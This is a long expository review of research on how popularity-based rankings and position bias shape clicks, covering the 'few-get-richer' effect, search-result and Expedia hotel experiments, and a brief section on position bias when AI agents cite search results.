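A lone false site gets almost 13 times the traffic of each true one, but four false sites disappear from view. Popularity helps false sites when their share of the clicks under a random ranking, 15%, exceeds their share of the sites, and hurts them when it falls short. Three false sites out of 21 make up 14.3%, so their scores drift up, while four make up 19%, so their scores drift down and torn searchers follow them less and less. This is also why the single false site ranks first whenever γ, the taste for like-minded news, exceeds $1/(M(1-p))$, which is only 0.106 in the example.

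Adding sites that report the truth can also reduce the number of people who read it, unless the last false site disappears too. Seventeen true sites together get all the traffic, but twenty get only 61%. The ranking's overall effect on how many people find the truth depends on how often each of these situations arises.

Their general result is that adding a site to a group that gives the same answer reduces the group's total traffic or leaves it unchanged. The exceptions are when the group grows from no sites to one, from a minority to a majority, or from all but one to all. In an example with 20 sites and μ = 0.9, for some values of γ, cutting the number of sites that correctly report a minority view from two to one nearly doubles the chance of a click on that view. Cutting a majority from 16 sites to 15 raises the chance of a click on the majority view by up to 15%.

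Here, unlike in the limit rankings of the 2019 model, a class does get more clicks in total each time it loses a site. This is because rank limits the leader's advantage. In a list with β = 1.22, first place carries only 1.22 times the weight of second, however many more clicks the leader has. A score has no such limit, so the only site in a class can collect the whole score that several sites would otherwise share.

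### How far the earlier result stretches

The amplification again comes from people who are willing to click on either kind of site. If γ is 0, everyone follows the supposed majority, and if γ is 1, everyone follows their own opinion. In both cases popularity cannot sway anybody, so the number of sites makes no difference. Germano and Sobbrio also try $p$ = μ = ½, so that people's hints carry no information and are two independent reasons to like a site. Some people then want only one kind of content, some want only the other, and some will trade one off against the other. The effect remains, so it does not depend on people knowing which sites are in the minority, or on one side being right.

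They then replace the scores with an ordered list and the probabilities with actual clicks, using β = 1.5 and starting the minority sites at the bottom. Traffic still falls as the number of sites grows, in much the same pattern, and this variant is close to the 2019 model. In another variant they hold the number of false sites at ten and vary the number of true sites from 0 to 20, which covers the case of two sites merging into one, and the effect persists. These are numerical examples for particular settings, whereas they prove the main result for the score model.

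Germano and Sobbrio also extend the model by raising each score to a power α, which sets how strongly people respond to rank. People ignore rank when α = 0, and α = 1 gives the model above. The advantage of the fewer appears for every α above 0, but fades as α becomes very large. The rich-get-richer effect requires α above 1. Between two sites that give the same answer, an early lead shrinks if α is below 1, stays the same if α is 1, and grows if α is above 1. For values of α up to 1, a class's total traffic doesn't depend on which sites started ahead. A ranking can therefore favour the smaller class without preserving early leads, which is the clearest theoretical reason for distinguishing the two effects.

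One objection is that if a lone false site gets 39% of the traffic, other people have a reason to set up their own, and each new one reduces the total traffic to false sites. Germano and Sobbrio leave new sites out of the model but doubt that they would remove the effect. Mainstream sites may not want to risk their reputation by publishing dubious claims, and a new site would start with a low rank and could take little traffic from the established one. This is plausible when the established site has a long head start, but less convincing for a new story, when no site has a high rank yet and copying is easy.

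Both models also imply that removing some sources of an unwanted kind might increase traffic to that kind. Germano and colleagues warn that bans could have this effect.

Later models from the same group keep β but drop the division by class size. In the 2025 model of D'Ignazi and colleagues, items and users have one of five political stances, from extreme left to extreme right, and the chance of a click is proportional to the rank weight times the user's taste for the item's stance. Doubling the number of articles with a given stance would therefore double that stance's total weight before rank is counted. Users in this model no longer choose a class first, but this doesn't affect the results because every stance starts with equal representation in the lists.

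D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, rewrote this version as a standard statistical model of choice and fitted it to the clicks of 370 people. Across the four news topics combined, both rank and political stance helped to explain what people clicked. When each topic was analysed separately, stance added nothing significant for immigration, and rank added nothing significant for climate change. Each list had two articles from each stance, so the data can't show whether a stance with fewer articles would have drawn more clicks per article.

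## The view that popularity rankings bring good items to the top

A crowd can be right much more often than any of its members. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they answer independently, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. Defenders of popularity rankings apply the same reasoning to clicks, which a random order would ignore. One click is weak evidence that an item is good, but a ranking based on thousands of clicks combines what thousands of people know, including people who looked further down the page than most users do.

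When items are ranked by earlier clicks, those clicks partly influence later ones, so the clicks are no longer independent. Popularity rankings therefore bring good items to the top only if enough people still choose on merit.

### Questions with one true answer

Germano and Sobbrio compared popularity ranking with random ranking in a model of people searching for the answer to a factual question. They measured the chance that a late searcher, who arrives after the ranking has settled, clicks a site that reports the truth. Each site is right only with some probability, so they averaged this chance over the possible numbers of correct sites.

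In the earlier example of 21 websites, 55% of searchers hold the right opinion ($p$ = 0.55) and the taste for like-minded news is γ = 0.33. If most sites are right, the false sites get 15% of clicks under a random ranking and, if there are at least four of them, none under a popularity ranking. If most sites are wrong, the true sites lose their clicks instead. They get 18% under a random ranking and, if there are between five and ten of them, none under a popularity ranking.

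The popularity ranking therefore gains $(1-p)\gamma$, or 15 points, when the majority of sites is right, and loses $p\gamma$, or 18 points, when it is wrong. It does better on average if the majority is right more than 55% of the time, which is $p$, the accuracy of one person's opinion. The ranking mostly spreads the websites' majority view, and the searchers' own hints matter less than one would expect from the comparison with a voting crowd.

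The advantage of the fewer complicates this, since ranking by popularity helps false sites when there are only one, two or three of them. The table averages over all possible numbers of true sites in the example.

| Chance that each site is right | Clicks on true sites, popularity ranking | Clicks on true sites, random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 73% |
| 70% | 96% | 83% |
| 80% | 91% | 85% |
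| 90% | 78% | 87% |

When each site is right 90% of the time, there are between one and three false sites in 74% of cases, and random order does better than the popularity ranking. Readers who use the popularity ranking are then worse informed than when each site is right only 70% of the time.

In Germano and Sobbrio's general result, popularity ranking does at least as well as random ranking, however accurate the sites are, if the taste for like-minded news is weak enough and people are good enough at telling which answer most sites give. With a stronger taste, it does so only if the sites' accuracy is below a limit, which falls as the taste grows. In the example with sites that are right 70% of the time, raising γ to 0.8 puts popularity ranking slightly behind random ranking, at 61.5% against 63.5%.

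This view depends mainly on the assumption that sites make their mistakes independently. If many sites copy the same false report, the majority is much more likely to be wrong, and a popularity ranking then places the few correct sites below the others.

*The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) reports a similar dependence on the starting point in a group experiment where people answered a question, saw social information and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in the 33 groups whose first vote was right and fell by 6.3 points in the 26 groups whose first vote was wrong. People who started with a wrong answer were more likely to change it than people who started with a right one (21% compared with 13%), but not by enough to make up for a wrong first vote.

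### One ranking for everybody or one for each group

Germano and Sobbrio also ask whether a search engine should personalise its ranking. They split searchers into two groups with different tastes for like-minded news and give each group its own ranking. A parameter λ sets how much each ranking discounts the other group's clicks, from 0 (one shared ranking) to 1 (two separate rankings).

Suppose the groups are equally large, with γ = 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other, and 4 of the 21 sites are false. With a shared ranking, false sites get about 2% of all clicks and 4% of the second group's clicks. With separate rankings, the first group stops clicking false sites altogether, but the second gives them 28% of its clicks, so their overall share rises to 14%. This happens because the first group's clicks no longer push false sites down in the second group's ranking. Personalisation also makes the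 two groups' reading differ more, and Germano and Sobbrio prove that for equally large groups this gap grows with λ.

With a single false site, the comparison reverses. The shared ranking gives that site 32% of all clicks, while separate rankings give it 21%, because the second group's clicks don't raise it in the first group's ranking. Personalisation tends to hurt when popularity ranking beats random ranking, and to help when it does not. In the examples Germano and Sobbrio plot, either a shared popularity ranking or a random one usually does better than a personalised one.

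All of this concerns questions with one true answer. When tastes differ, as in choosing where to have dinner, Germano and Sobbrio expect personalisation to do better, because one person's click is then poor evidence of what another would like.

### How much reliance on popularity helps

Songs and videos have no true answer, but they can differ in quality. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, modelled a market with a fixed number of items whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each choice follows popularity with probability $b$, and quality otherwise. (They call this probability β, which here already stands for the rank factor.) The chance that the next choice falls on an item of quality $q$ at rank $r$ is

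$$b\,\frac{r^{-\alpha}}{\sum r'^{-\alpha}} + (1-b)\,\frac{q}{\sum q'}$$

where the sums run over all items. The exponent α is the cost of exploring. At α = 0 popularity-based choices ignore rank, and at α = 1 the second item gets half as many of them as the first.

Each simulation consisted of a million choices, with a thousand simulations for each setting of α between 0 and 3 and $b$ between 0 and 1. The main measure was the average quality of the items people chose, which is about 2/3 if everybody chooses by quality and 1/2 if everybody chooses by popularity. The highest average came at α = 1 and $b$ of about 0.4. When α was small, any reliance on popularity lowered the average, and when α was above 1, the best $b$ shrank as α grew.

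A list of 100 items shows why an intermediate value of $b$ is best. If the items were in perfect order of quality, popularity-based choices at α = 1 would have an average quality of 0.81, because they go mainly to the top. Choosing on quality alone gives an average of 2/3, so people do better by using the list when its order is good. But only quality-based choices can put the items in order, and if $b$ is too high, there are too few of them to correct the effects of early luck.

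Even at the best setting, a wrong order at the very top of the list is hard to correct. With $b$ = 0.4 and α = 1, an item of quality 0.1 in first place gets 7.8% of choices, while an item of quality 0.9 just below it gets 4.9%, so the worse item stays ahead. Around 20th place, an item needs a quality advantage of only about 0.015 to overtake its neighbour. Good items usually reach the top because they tend to get ahead early. At α = 2, first place alone gets 61% of the popularity-based choices, compared with 19% at α = 1, so a mistake there does much more harm. In simulations by Nematzadeh and colleagues, the ranking at α = 2 settled early on a worse order.

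In the model, a fixed fraction of choices (60% at the best setting) depends on quality alone, as if these users had judged every item on the list, which is a generous assumption. The newer *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (2026) simulates 500 users who divide their attention among five channels, varying the weight given to quality, the influence of other users and feedback from popularity. When quality had enough weight, the channels' popularity followed their quality. When its weight was only 0.10, against 0.45 for each of the other two factors, channels of different quality could be similarly popular, and in some runs a worse channel did very well because of an early lead.

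### New items

A fixed list is also a favourable case for popularity rankings because every item starts at the same time. *The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks* (Zhang, Medo and colleagues, 2018) keeps the two ways of choosing but adds one new item at each step, until there are 10,000. Each new item links to six earlier ones, as a scientific paper cites older papers, and an item's popularity is the number of links it has received.

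Old items have had more time to collect links, so a ranking by total links favours them whatever their quality. Zhang and colleagues compared this ranking with an age-corrected one, which scores each item by how many standard deviations its link count is above the average for items of about the same age. With 70% of choices following the ranking and α = 1, the correlation between final popularity and quality was 0.12 with the ordinary ranking and 0.35 with the corrected one. The corrected ranking did better at every setting in which the ranking had any influence, and it spread the links more evenly.

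They also tried a random ranking. When α was large, items' final popularity matched their quality better with a random order than with a popularity ranking, and above α = 1 random order beat even the age-corrected ranking on this measure. But the age-corrected ranking did best throughout at getting the 100 best items into the 100 most popular. When attention concentrates on a few top places, the best items can still stand out, while the thousands of others get too few links to tell them apart. Popularity can therefore identify the best items fairly well even when it ranks the rest badly. A random list also doesn't help someone looking for a good item, even if the links people make elsewhere still reflect quality.

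Zhang and colleagues then fitted the model to citations among physics papers. For 1,615 papers on networks, the model fit best when half of all choices followed a ranking by plain citation counts and α = 0.5. When they regrew the network with the age-corrected ranking, citations spread more widely. This doesn't show that better papers would have gained, because nobody had measured the papers' quality and the researchers used the age-corrected score as a stand-in for quality.

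### People who resist the crowd

These models assume that some people choose on merit. The sociologist van de Rijt (2019) looked for evidence of this in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. He starts from the premise that a worse option keeps its lead only if new people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A if they knew nothing about others' choices, but by accident 95% of the first people chose it. If the next people choose A at a rate halfway between those two figures, 55% of them choose it. This lowers A's overall share, so the people after them choose A less often. Under this halfway rule, A's share keeps falling toward 15%.

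Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier studies and found this pattern in all of them, with a single exception among the 16 parallel groups of the first Music Lab study. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, 37% of people gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone before them had done so. When one person in the group answered correctly, that share fell to 9%. Another study tested information cascades by paying participants to guess which of two urns a ball came from. After about 90% of earlier guesses had been wrong, 77% of people guessed wrong, and after about 64% had been wrong, 57% did. Participants gave some weight to their own ball, although in theory they should have ignored it and copied the crowd, and this slowly corrects the crowd.

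He then ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who made seven choices between pairs of items such as pictures, songs and policy ideas. One group saw no counts, and between 31% and 41% of them chose the less popular option in each pair, which is called "worse" here only for that reason. Another group saw counts that falsely started with at least 100 choices for the worse option and 7 to 9 for the better one. The first 100 people in that group chose the worse option about half the time, but by the end the better option was ahead in all seven pairs.

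This is good evidence that showing people a popularity count isn't usually enough to keep a bad option on top. But participants saw both options side by side in random order, so the experiment provides little evidence about position bias. Van de Rijt also ran a version in which popularity determined what people saw. Each participant could choose only between the options that two randomly drawn earlier participants had picked, and if both had picked the same one, the computer recorded it as the participant's choice. When one option started with a 93% share, only about 13% of people would have had a real choice at first. The worse option locked in for two of the seven pairs.

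The difference matters for ranked lists, and *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why. The paper examines what happens when one of two options just overtakes the other. If the worse option's chance of being chosen jumps when it takes the lead, and the jump is larger than the gap between the two options' chances when they are tied, the worse option can stay ahead for good. If influence instead grows smoothly with popularity, a small gap in appeal is often enough for the better option to recover. In three experiments with parallel groups, on politics, facts and taste, comparing the jump with the gap predicted most cases of lock-in.

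A ranked list produces such a jump because one extra click can swap two places. In the two-item example with β = 1.22, an item whose rival is 15% more attractive gets 41.6% of clicks in second place and 51.5% in first, a jump of 9.9 points. The gap between the items' click shares when they are tied in clicks is only 6.9 points, less than the jump, so the worse item can stay in first place. If the rival is 30% more attractive, the gap is 12.9 points and the jump 9.7, so the better item eventually takes first place. Van de Rijt argues that neighbouring places on a long list get nearly equal exposure, which lets better items climb one place at a time. That holds if the items differ in quality by more than the rank factor.

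Self-correction also depends on who is choosing. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* applied van de Rijt's test to 13 populations of AI agents that recommended songs based on their lyrics. When the list was sorted by recommendations, later choices were on average no closer to the agents' independent preferences than earlier ones. Models that scored higher on a general capability benchmark followed the crowd less, but did not always correct its mistakes.

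### Many searches instead of one list

A different defence is that nobody sees a single list of the whole web. *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006) starts from Cho and Roy's argument that search makes popular pages more popular. If people only followed links, a page with 100 times as many links as another would get about 100 times the other page's traffic. If they only searched, it would get about 4,000 times as much by the paper's measurements and about 30,000 times as much by Cho and Roy's.

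Fortunato and colleagues checked both models against 28,164 websites, using Yahoo to count links and a browser toolbar from the company Alexa to estimate traffic. Traffic rose more slowly than the number of links, so popular sites had less of an advantage than either model predicted. They explain that a search ranks only the pages that match it, so a page that ranks 500,000th among a million can still come fifth if only ten pages match. Using the number of results from 200,000 real AltaVista searches, they simulated 4.5 million searches on a network of a million pages and closely reproduced the measured relationship between links and traffic.

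This removes much of the worry that one winner will take all the web's traffic, but it depends on people searching for many different and fairly specific things. It no longer holds when everybody types the same few words or a platform shows everybody the same trending list. The study also doesn't show that better pages get the traffic, because it measured links and visits, not quality. Germano and Sobbrio add that rich-get-richer dynamics can persist within a topic even if total traffic is spread widely. The few-get-richer effect likewise concerns how clicks divide within a single list, so varied searches do not rule it out.

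## How far does position alone decide what people click?

All three views of popularity rankings depend on how strongly position affects clicks. If the rank factor β is close to 1, a lucky lead seldom lasts and a small class gains little from reaching the top. A large β lets an item hold first place against much better ones. The experiment with cats and dogs gave a β of 1.22, and a 2025 experiment with news articles gave 1.09. At 1.09, the first of ten equally good items gets about 14% of the clicks and the last about 7%. Experiments with search results and hotels show that β also varies with position in the list.

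### Why raw click curves mislead

The simplest measure of position bias, counting the clicks at each place in a list, also picks up differences in how much people want the items. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) cites an industry count from 2014 in which the first result on Google got 31% of clicks and the first five together got more than two thirds. But Google puts the results it expects people to want at the top, and those results would get more clicks than the others in any order.

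Suppose every user looks at the first result and half look at the tenth. Among those who look, 60% find the first result attractive enough to click, compared with 20% for the tenth. The click rates are then 60% and 10%. Position accounts for only a factor of two in this sixfold difference, and attractiveness accounts for the remaining factor of three.

A popularity-based ranking makes the effects of position and quality especially hard to separate, because an item's place depends on its past clicks, which depend partly on how much people like it. Adjusting for quality afterwards works only if the researcher can observe everything about the items that affected the order. Experimenters avoid this problem by changing the order themselves.

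### Search results in altered order

The Google study by Joachims and colleagues, in which some students saw the top two results swapped, also gives a rough estimate of the size of position bias. The table includes both these students and those who saw the original order, and shows the number of searches in which a student clicked only one of the top two results.

| Judges' comparison of the top two results | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
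|---|---|---|
| First looks better | 34 | 2 |
| Equal | 20 | 4 |
| Second looks better | 15 | 9 |

If the better result is more attractive by a factor of $q$, the click formula predicts that the odds of a click on the first result rather than the second should be $\beta q$ when the first is better, $\beta$ when they are equal and $\beta/q$ when the second is better. The top and bottom rows together give a $\beta$ of about 5.3 and a $q$ of about 3.2, and the middle row alone gives a $\beta$ of 5. Being listed first thus multiplied a result's odds by about five, and looking better than the other result multiplied them by about three.

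These counts are small and come from 11 students, so a few different clicks would change them a lot. A β of 5 also can't hold all the way down a page, because the first of ten equally good results would then get almost two million times as many clicks as the last. Part of the effect comes from people who clicked the first result without considering the second. In the first phase of the study, only 57% of clicks on the first result came after the student had looked at the second.

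The students who saw the whole page in reverse order partly corrected for it. The average position of their clicks was 4.03, compared with 2.66 in the normal order. On a page of ten results, the average would have stayed at 2.66 if only position had mattered and moved to about 8.3 if only relevance had mattered. It moved about a quarter of the way. These students also looked at more results and clicked less often, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80.

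*In Google We Trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), by the same five researchers and Lori Lorigo, found that students who got worse search results examined them more closely but still succeeded less often in the tasks. Relying on the order therefore did them some harm.

In 2016 Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the design with 25 students in Germany, who each did ten tasks such as finding the homepage of a Hamburg zoo. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks when it was shown first, 55% when it was shown second and 50% when it was shown tenth. Position influenced what students looked at more than relevance did, but relevance had a much stronger influence on what they clicked.

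Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that people may have become better at searching, and that their participants, who mostly studied library and information subjects, may have been better than most. How they measured relevance could also explain some of the difference. Students rated the results straight after each task, when they already knew which one had given them the answer, so their ratings were likely to agree with their clicks. With about eight people in each group, the study is weak evidence that trust in Google has declined, but better evidence that a clearly superior result can attract clicks even at the bottom of a page.

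### Hotels in random order

Expedia, the travel site, ran a much larger experiment between November 2012 and June 2013, showing some users its normal ranking of hotels and others the hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 searches from this period, about a third of which listed hotels in random order. Because chance decided where each hotel appeared in those searches, any difference in clicks between places had to come from position.

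In the random lists, hotels in the top five places had a click rate 6.2 percentage points higher than hotels below 20th place. The advantage was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10, 1.4 points for places 11 to 15 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20.

In the random lists, a hotel's position made practically no difference to whether people booked it once they had opened its page. About 7% of clicks led to a booking, and the estimated difference in this rate between the top five places and those below 20th was 0.01 points, with a standard error of 0.28. In Expedia's normal ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click. Expedia had put the hotels that people were likelier to book at the top, so that data alone could wrongly suggest that a high place persuades people to book.

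Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the data can't show whether a bad order makes people leave without clicking anything. Expedia also included a disproportionate number of searches that ended in a booking, so the 7% is not a typical booking rate. Neither limitation should much affect comparisons between positions within the random lists.

Ursu also expressed the effect in dollars, with a model of how people search. The list shows a hotel's price, stars and location for free. Opening its page reveals how well it suits the user, but takes an effort $c$ that grows with its place $r$ in the list:

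$$c = e^{k + \delta r}$$

Each hotel has a reservation value $z$, the value at which the expected gain from opening the page just equals the effort:

$$c = E[\max(u - z,\, 0)]$$

Here $u$ is what the hotel turns out to be worth to the user. Under a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman derived in 1979, the user should open the hotel with the highest $z$ first, then the next highest, and stop when the best one so far is worth more than every remaining $z$. A lower place on the list raises $c$, which lowers $z$, so the user opens that hotel later or never. The model allows users to skip around the list, and those who opened two or more hotels jumped an average of 12 places between them.

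The thesis estimated the extra effort of going one place lower at $2.64, and the 2018 *Marketing Science* version of *The Power of Rankings* put it at $1.92. Earlier estimates without random order had reached $35. The price cut needed to make up for a lower place is larger than $1.92. In the thesis's estimates for clicks, moving down one place loses a hotel about as many clicks as raising its price by $14. The effort and price figures differ because users make the effort for every hotel they open but pay the price only for the one they book.

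### Which hotels gain most from a high place

Greminger's *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2026) uses the same random lists to measure the effect of each step in rank near the top separately. The last column of the table roughly converts these effects into rank factors, using the average click rate of 4.3% per listing.

| Move | Gain in click rate | Approximate rank factor |
|---|---|---|
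| From 2nd to 1st | 2.4 points | 1.3 |
| From 3rd to 2nd | 1.3 points | 1.2 |
| From 4th to 3rd | 1.7 points | 1.35 |
| Each place further down | 0.09 points | 1.02 to 1.04 |

The first three steps down the ranking account for about two thirds of the difference between 1st and 34th place. If position had the same effect in a popularity ranking, a hotel would need to be 20% to 35% more attractive than the one above to overtake it near the top, but only about 4% more attractive below third place. Early luck would then matter mostly for the first few places. The few-get-richer effect could also survive. In Germano and colleagues' model, with only indifferent users, a class of eight or fewer items out of 20 would still rise past all of these steps, provided that people choose the class first.

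*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* reports, as one of its main findings, that cheaper and more attractive hotels benefit more from a high position. On average, moving up one place adds 0.14 points to a hotel's click rate. The gain is about 0.05 points smaller for a hotel that costs $100 more and 0.03 points larger for one with an extra star.

The click formula multiplies an item's attractiveness by a weight for its place, so an item that is twice as attractive gains twice as many clicks from the same move. In Greminger's estimates, an extra star raises a hotel's click rate by 2 percentage points, or 47% of the average rate, but raises its gain from a higher place by only 24% of the average gain. A price difference of $100 changes the click rate by 43% of its average and the gain from a higher place by 36% of its average. More attractive hotels therefore gain more from a higher place,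 but less than the formula implies.

In an earlier version, *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (2022), Greminger attributed the pattern to many people stopping before they have seen the whole list. If two hotels swap the first two places, people who would have looked at both choose the one they like better in either order. People who look only at the first hotel either book it or book nothing, and more of them book when it is the better hotel. The better hotel therefore gains more bookings by moving into first place than the worse one loses by leaving it.

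Studies of search advertising have found the opposite, that ads with high click rates gain less from a high position. Greminger suggests that people who search on Google often know what they want and will find it wherever it appears, whereas people looking for a hotel are comparing options.

### Why people click what stands high

Some people seem to pay more attention to position than others. Edelman and Lai (2016), in *Design of Search Engine Services*, studied a natural experiment in which people who made similar Google searches got different pages, some with Google's Flight Search service in a prominent place. Flight Search increased clicks on paid listings by more than half and reduced clicks on the ordinary results by about the same number. In their explanation, users who respond to a listing's position and appearance became more likely to click Flight Search, while users who choose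 by relevance turned to the paid listings. A prominent listing can therefore change how people use the rest of the page, which a single β doesn't capture.

Researchers disagree about why position matters. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) offers two explanations. People may save effort by taking the first result that seems good enough, or they may trust the search engine's expertise and treat a high rank as a sign of a good result. Ursu found evidence against a third explanation, that people value an item more because it ranks high. Users who opened a top-ranked hotel did not book it more often than users who opened a lower-ranked one.

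There is evidence for both effort and trust. The Cornell students looked much less at the results they had to scroll to see, those below the first five or six, which suggests that effort matters. But they also preferred the first result to the second, though they looked at both about equally often, which suggests that trust matters too.

Position might affect clicks because users take a lower rank as a sign of a worse hotel, or because lower results take more effort to reach. Ursu tried to separate these explanations using a feature of Expedia's page. In most searches, Expedia put an advertisement for an unnamed discounted hotel in fifth place, which moved the fifth hotel down to sixth. It was still fifth among the named hotels, so users had no new reason to think less of it, but they had to go further to reach it. Its click rate was 1.8 percentage points lower, and Ursu concludes that position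 works through effort.

This is the weakest part of the Expedia evidence. The standard error of the estimate is 1 point, only about 7% of the random lists lacked the advertisements, and the data don't include clicks on the advertisements. The drop is also more than twice the average drop of 0.7 points per place between the top five and the next five, so the advertisement itself may have drawn people away.

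Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, argues that position would matter even if people made no mistakes. In Ma's model, a search engine can't observe exactly how relevant an item is to a user, so it orders items by a noisy estimate. The user knows that the order is informative but imperfect. Inspecting an item costs a fixed amount $c$ and reveals its relevance. The user can stop at any time and take the best item found so far, or an alternative that is not on the list. After $\tau$ inspections the payoff is

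$$U = M_\tau - \tau c$$

where $M_\tau$ is the relevance of the best option available. The user also doesn't know how good the page is as a whole, so each inspected item is evidence about the rest.

A user does best to go down from the top and stop when the best item so far is far enough above the estimated quality of the page. A user may stop after the first item because they trusted the ranking enough to stop there whatever they found, because the item is excellent, or because it is so bad that the rest of the page no longer seems worth the effort. These cases look the same in a log of how far people went. A mediocre first item keeps people searching more reliably than a very good or very bad one.

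In the model, a rational user who believes that a list puts suitable hotels first favours the top even if the order is random, and Expedia's users presumably believed this. Experiments with random order therefore measure the effect of position correctly, but they can't show whether people are careless or are sensibly relying on lists that are usually well ordered. To find out, one would have to change what people believe about the order. Burghardt and colleagues did this on a small scale when they labelled the top one of two answers as the more popular, which made people more likely to pick it. With only two answers on the screen, the effort of reading further can hardly explain the increase.

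Ma tested the approach on search logs from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Rankings learned from how far people went down the page agreed better with expert judgements than those learned from clicks. This supports the idea that stopping points carry information about relevance, but people could stop at informative points without being rational in Ma's sense. The model also leaves out the short descriptions people can read before clicking, which the Cornell judges compared.

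The better a popularity ranking is, the sooner people stop looking, and the less the platform learns about the items further down. A good item ranked too low may therefore take longer to get clicks in a generally good list than in a worse one.

### When the reader is an AI system

AI systems that answer questions from the web also work from ranked results, reading some of the pages and citing those they use. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) examined whether such a system favours the top of the list. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions using searches that each returned five pages. It cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared in first place and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth.

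This is also a raw curve, so Selvam and Ghosh ran an experiment to isolate position. They found 113 pairs of pages that came from the same search and contained evidence for the same fact. For each pair, they replayed the recorded conversation with the pages in both orders and had the model write its answer again. A page was 7.9 percentage points more likely to be cited when it appeared above the other (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9), but the result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. In 56 further pairs, the measured effect was exactly zero, with an interval from −5.4 to 5.4.

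The 42 points and the 7.9 points come from different sets of pages, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of the gap that position causes. Still, the raw curve clearly overstates the effect of position. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect for large moves. In the ten pairs with pages at opposite ends of the list, the higher position added 30 points, but nine similar pairs in the second set showed almost no effect. In 15% of cases, repeating the same prompt changed whether the model cited a page, so results from so few pairs can easily be misleading.

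The AI agent had less reason than a person to favour the top, because it received the text of all five pages at once and didn't have to scroll or open anything. A typical answer had 29 citations to six different pages, so citing one page seldom excluded another. An agent that had to pick a single hotel or product might behave differently. Selvam and Ghosh contrast their result with a 2026 study by Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, who gave six models two competing sources and found that position and relevance had the most influence on which one each model cited first.

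Other research suggests that position has weak effects in realistic conditions. Selvam and Ghosh cite two 2025 studies in which position affected models less when the documents resembled real search results than when researchers constructed them for the test. In the herding experiment described earlier, most AI models also showed less position bias than the human participants.

The ranking can still have a large effect before the AI reads anything. In Selvam and Ghosh's set-up, a page in sixth place could not be cited from that search, however good it was. If an agent treats its five pages evenly, a popularity ranking would have a sharp cut-off at fifth place, much like the feed of 12 posts in the simulation by Morini and colleagues.

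### What "regardless of quality" can mean

The same item gets more clicks when it is ranked higher, and the difference can outweigh a real difference in quality. Ursu estimates that ranking a hotel in the top five instead of below 20th adds about as many clicks as almost four extra stars. Moving up a single place has a much smaller effect, equal to that of a price cut of $14 a night in Ursu's estimates and $8 in Greminger's, for hotels that cost $160 to $170 on average.

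Position alone does not decide what people click, because quality also matters. The German students chose Google's best result half the time even when it was at the bottom of the page. A high position also doesn't help every item equally, since the more attractive hotels gained more from it.

On Expedia, too, position affected which hotels people opened but not how they judged them afterward. A ranking by total bookings would still be biased by position, because hotels that more people open get more bookings. A ranking by bookings per opened page would largely avoid this bias. News articles and videos seldom have a later step as clear as a booking. If the platform counts only clicks, a poor article that readers leave at once gains as much popularity from each click as a good one that they read to the end.

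## Does a smaller category gain when people do the clicking?

Germano and colleagues ran the only experiment to test the few-get-richer effect directly for their 2019 paper. Three pictures of dogs got more clicks in total than seventeen did, with one list per condition and about 100 people per list. The result fits their model, but the model assumes that people choose a class before they choose an item. Without that assumption, the effect shrinks or disappears.

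### The cat-and-dog experiment

Germano and colleagues recruited 786 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $0.15 each. Participants first said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither. They then saw a vertical list of 20 buttons, each leading to a photo of a cat or a dog, and had to click one and rate the photo. They could see only three or four buttons without scrolling. Having to rate the photo gave them a reason to choose by taste, and the researchers did not analyse the ratings.

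The list had 17, 12, 8 or 3 dog pictures, which always started at the bottom, and the rest were cat pictures. For each mix, one group saw a list that re-sorted after every click, with the most clicked picture on top. Another group saw a list that stayed in its starting order. The table gives the share of clicks that went to dog pictures.

| Dog pictures out of 20 | Fixed order | Order by clicks |
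|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |

Seventeen dog pictures got more clicks than three when the order was fixed, but fewer when the pictures were re-sorted by clicks. For each number of dog pictures, the fixed-order and re-sorted groups had the same pictures and starting order, so the difference between them shows the effect of re-sorting. Re-sorting raised the dog pictures' share of clicks by 44 percentage points when there were three and by 9 when there were seventeen.

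The researchers fitted their model to all the clicks and estimated β at 1.22. If rank had no effect, a cat person would choose a cat 74% of the time and a dog person would choose one 8% of the time.

### How much the experiment can show

The gap between 71% and 53% is about 2.6 standard errors if each click counts as a separate observation. But in a list that re-sorts itself, each click influences the next. Analytis and colleagues note that such lists can settle in more than one order, so each list is a single observation.

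Dog people also outnumbered cat people, 55% to 30%, so dog pictures would have done well in almost any list. The table compares the actual shares in the re-sorted lists with the shares that each group's mix of people would have produced, given their estimated preferences, if rank had no influence. It also shows the average of 1,000 simulations that Germano and colleagues ran with the same mix.

| Dog pictures | Dog people in the group | Expected without rank | Simulated with rank | Actual |
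|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 55% | 65% | 46% | 53% |
| 12 | 50% | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 8 | 65% | 71% | 73% | 76% |
| 3 | 55% | 66% | 76% | 71% |

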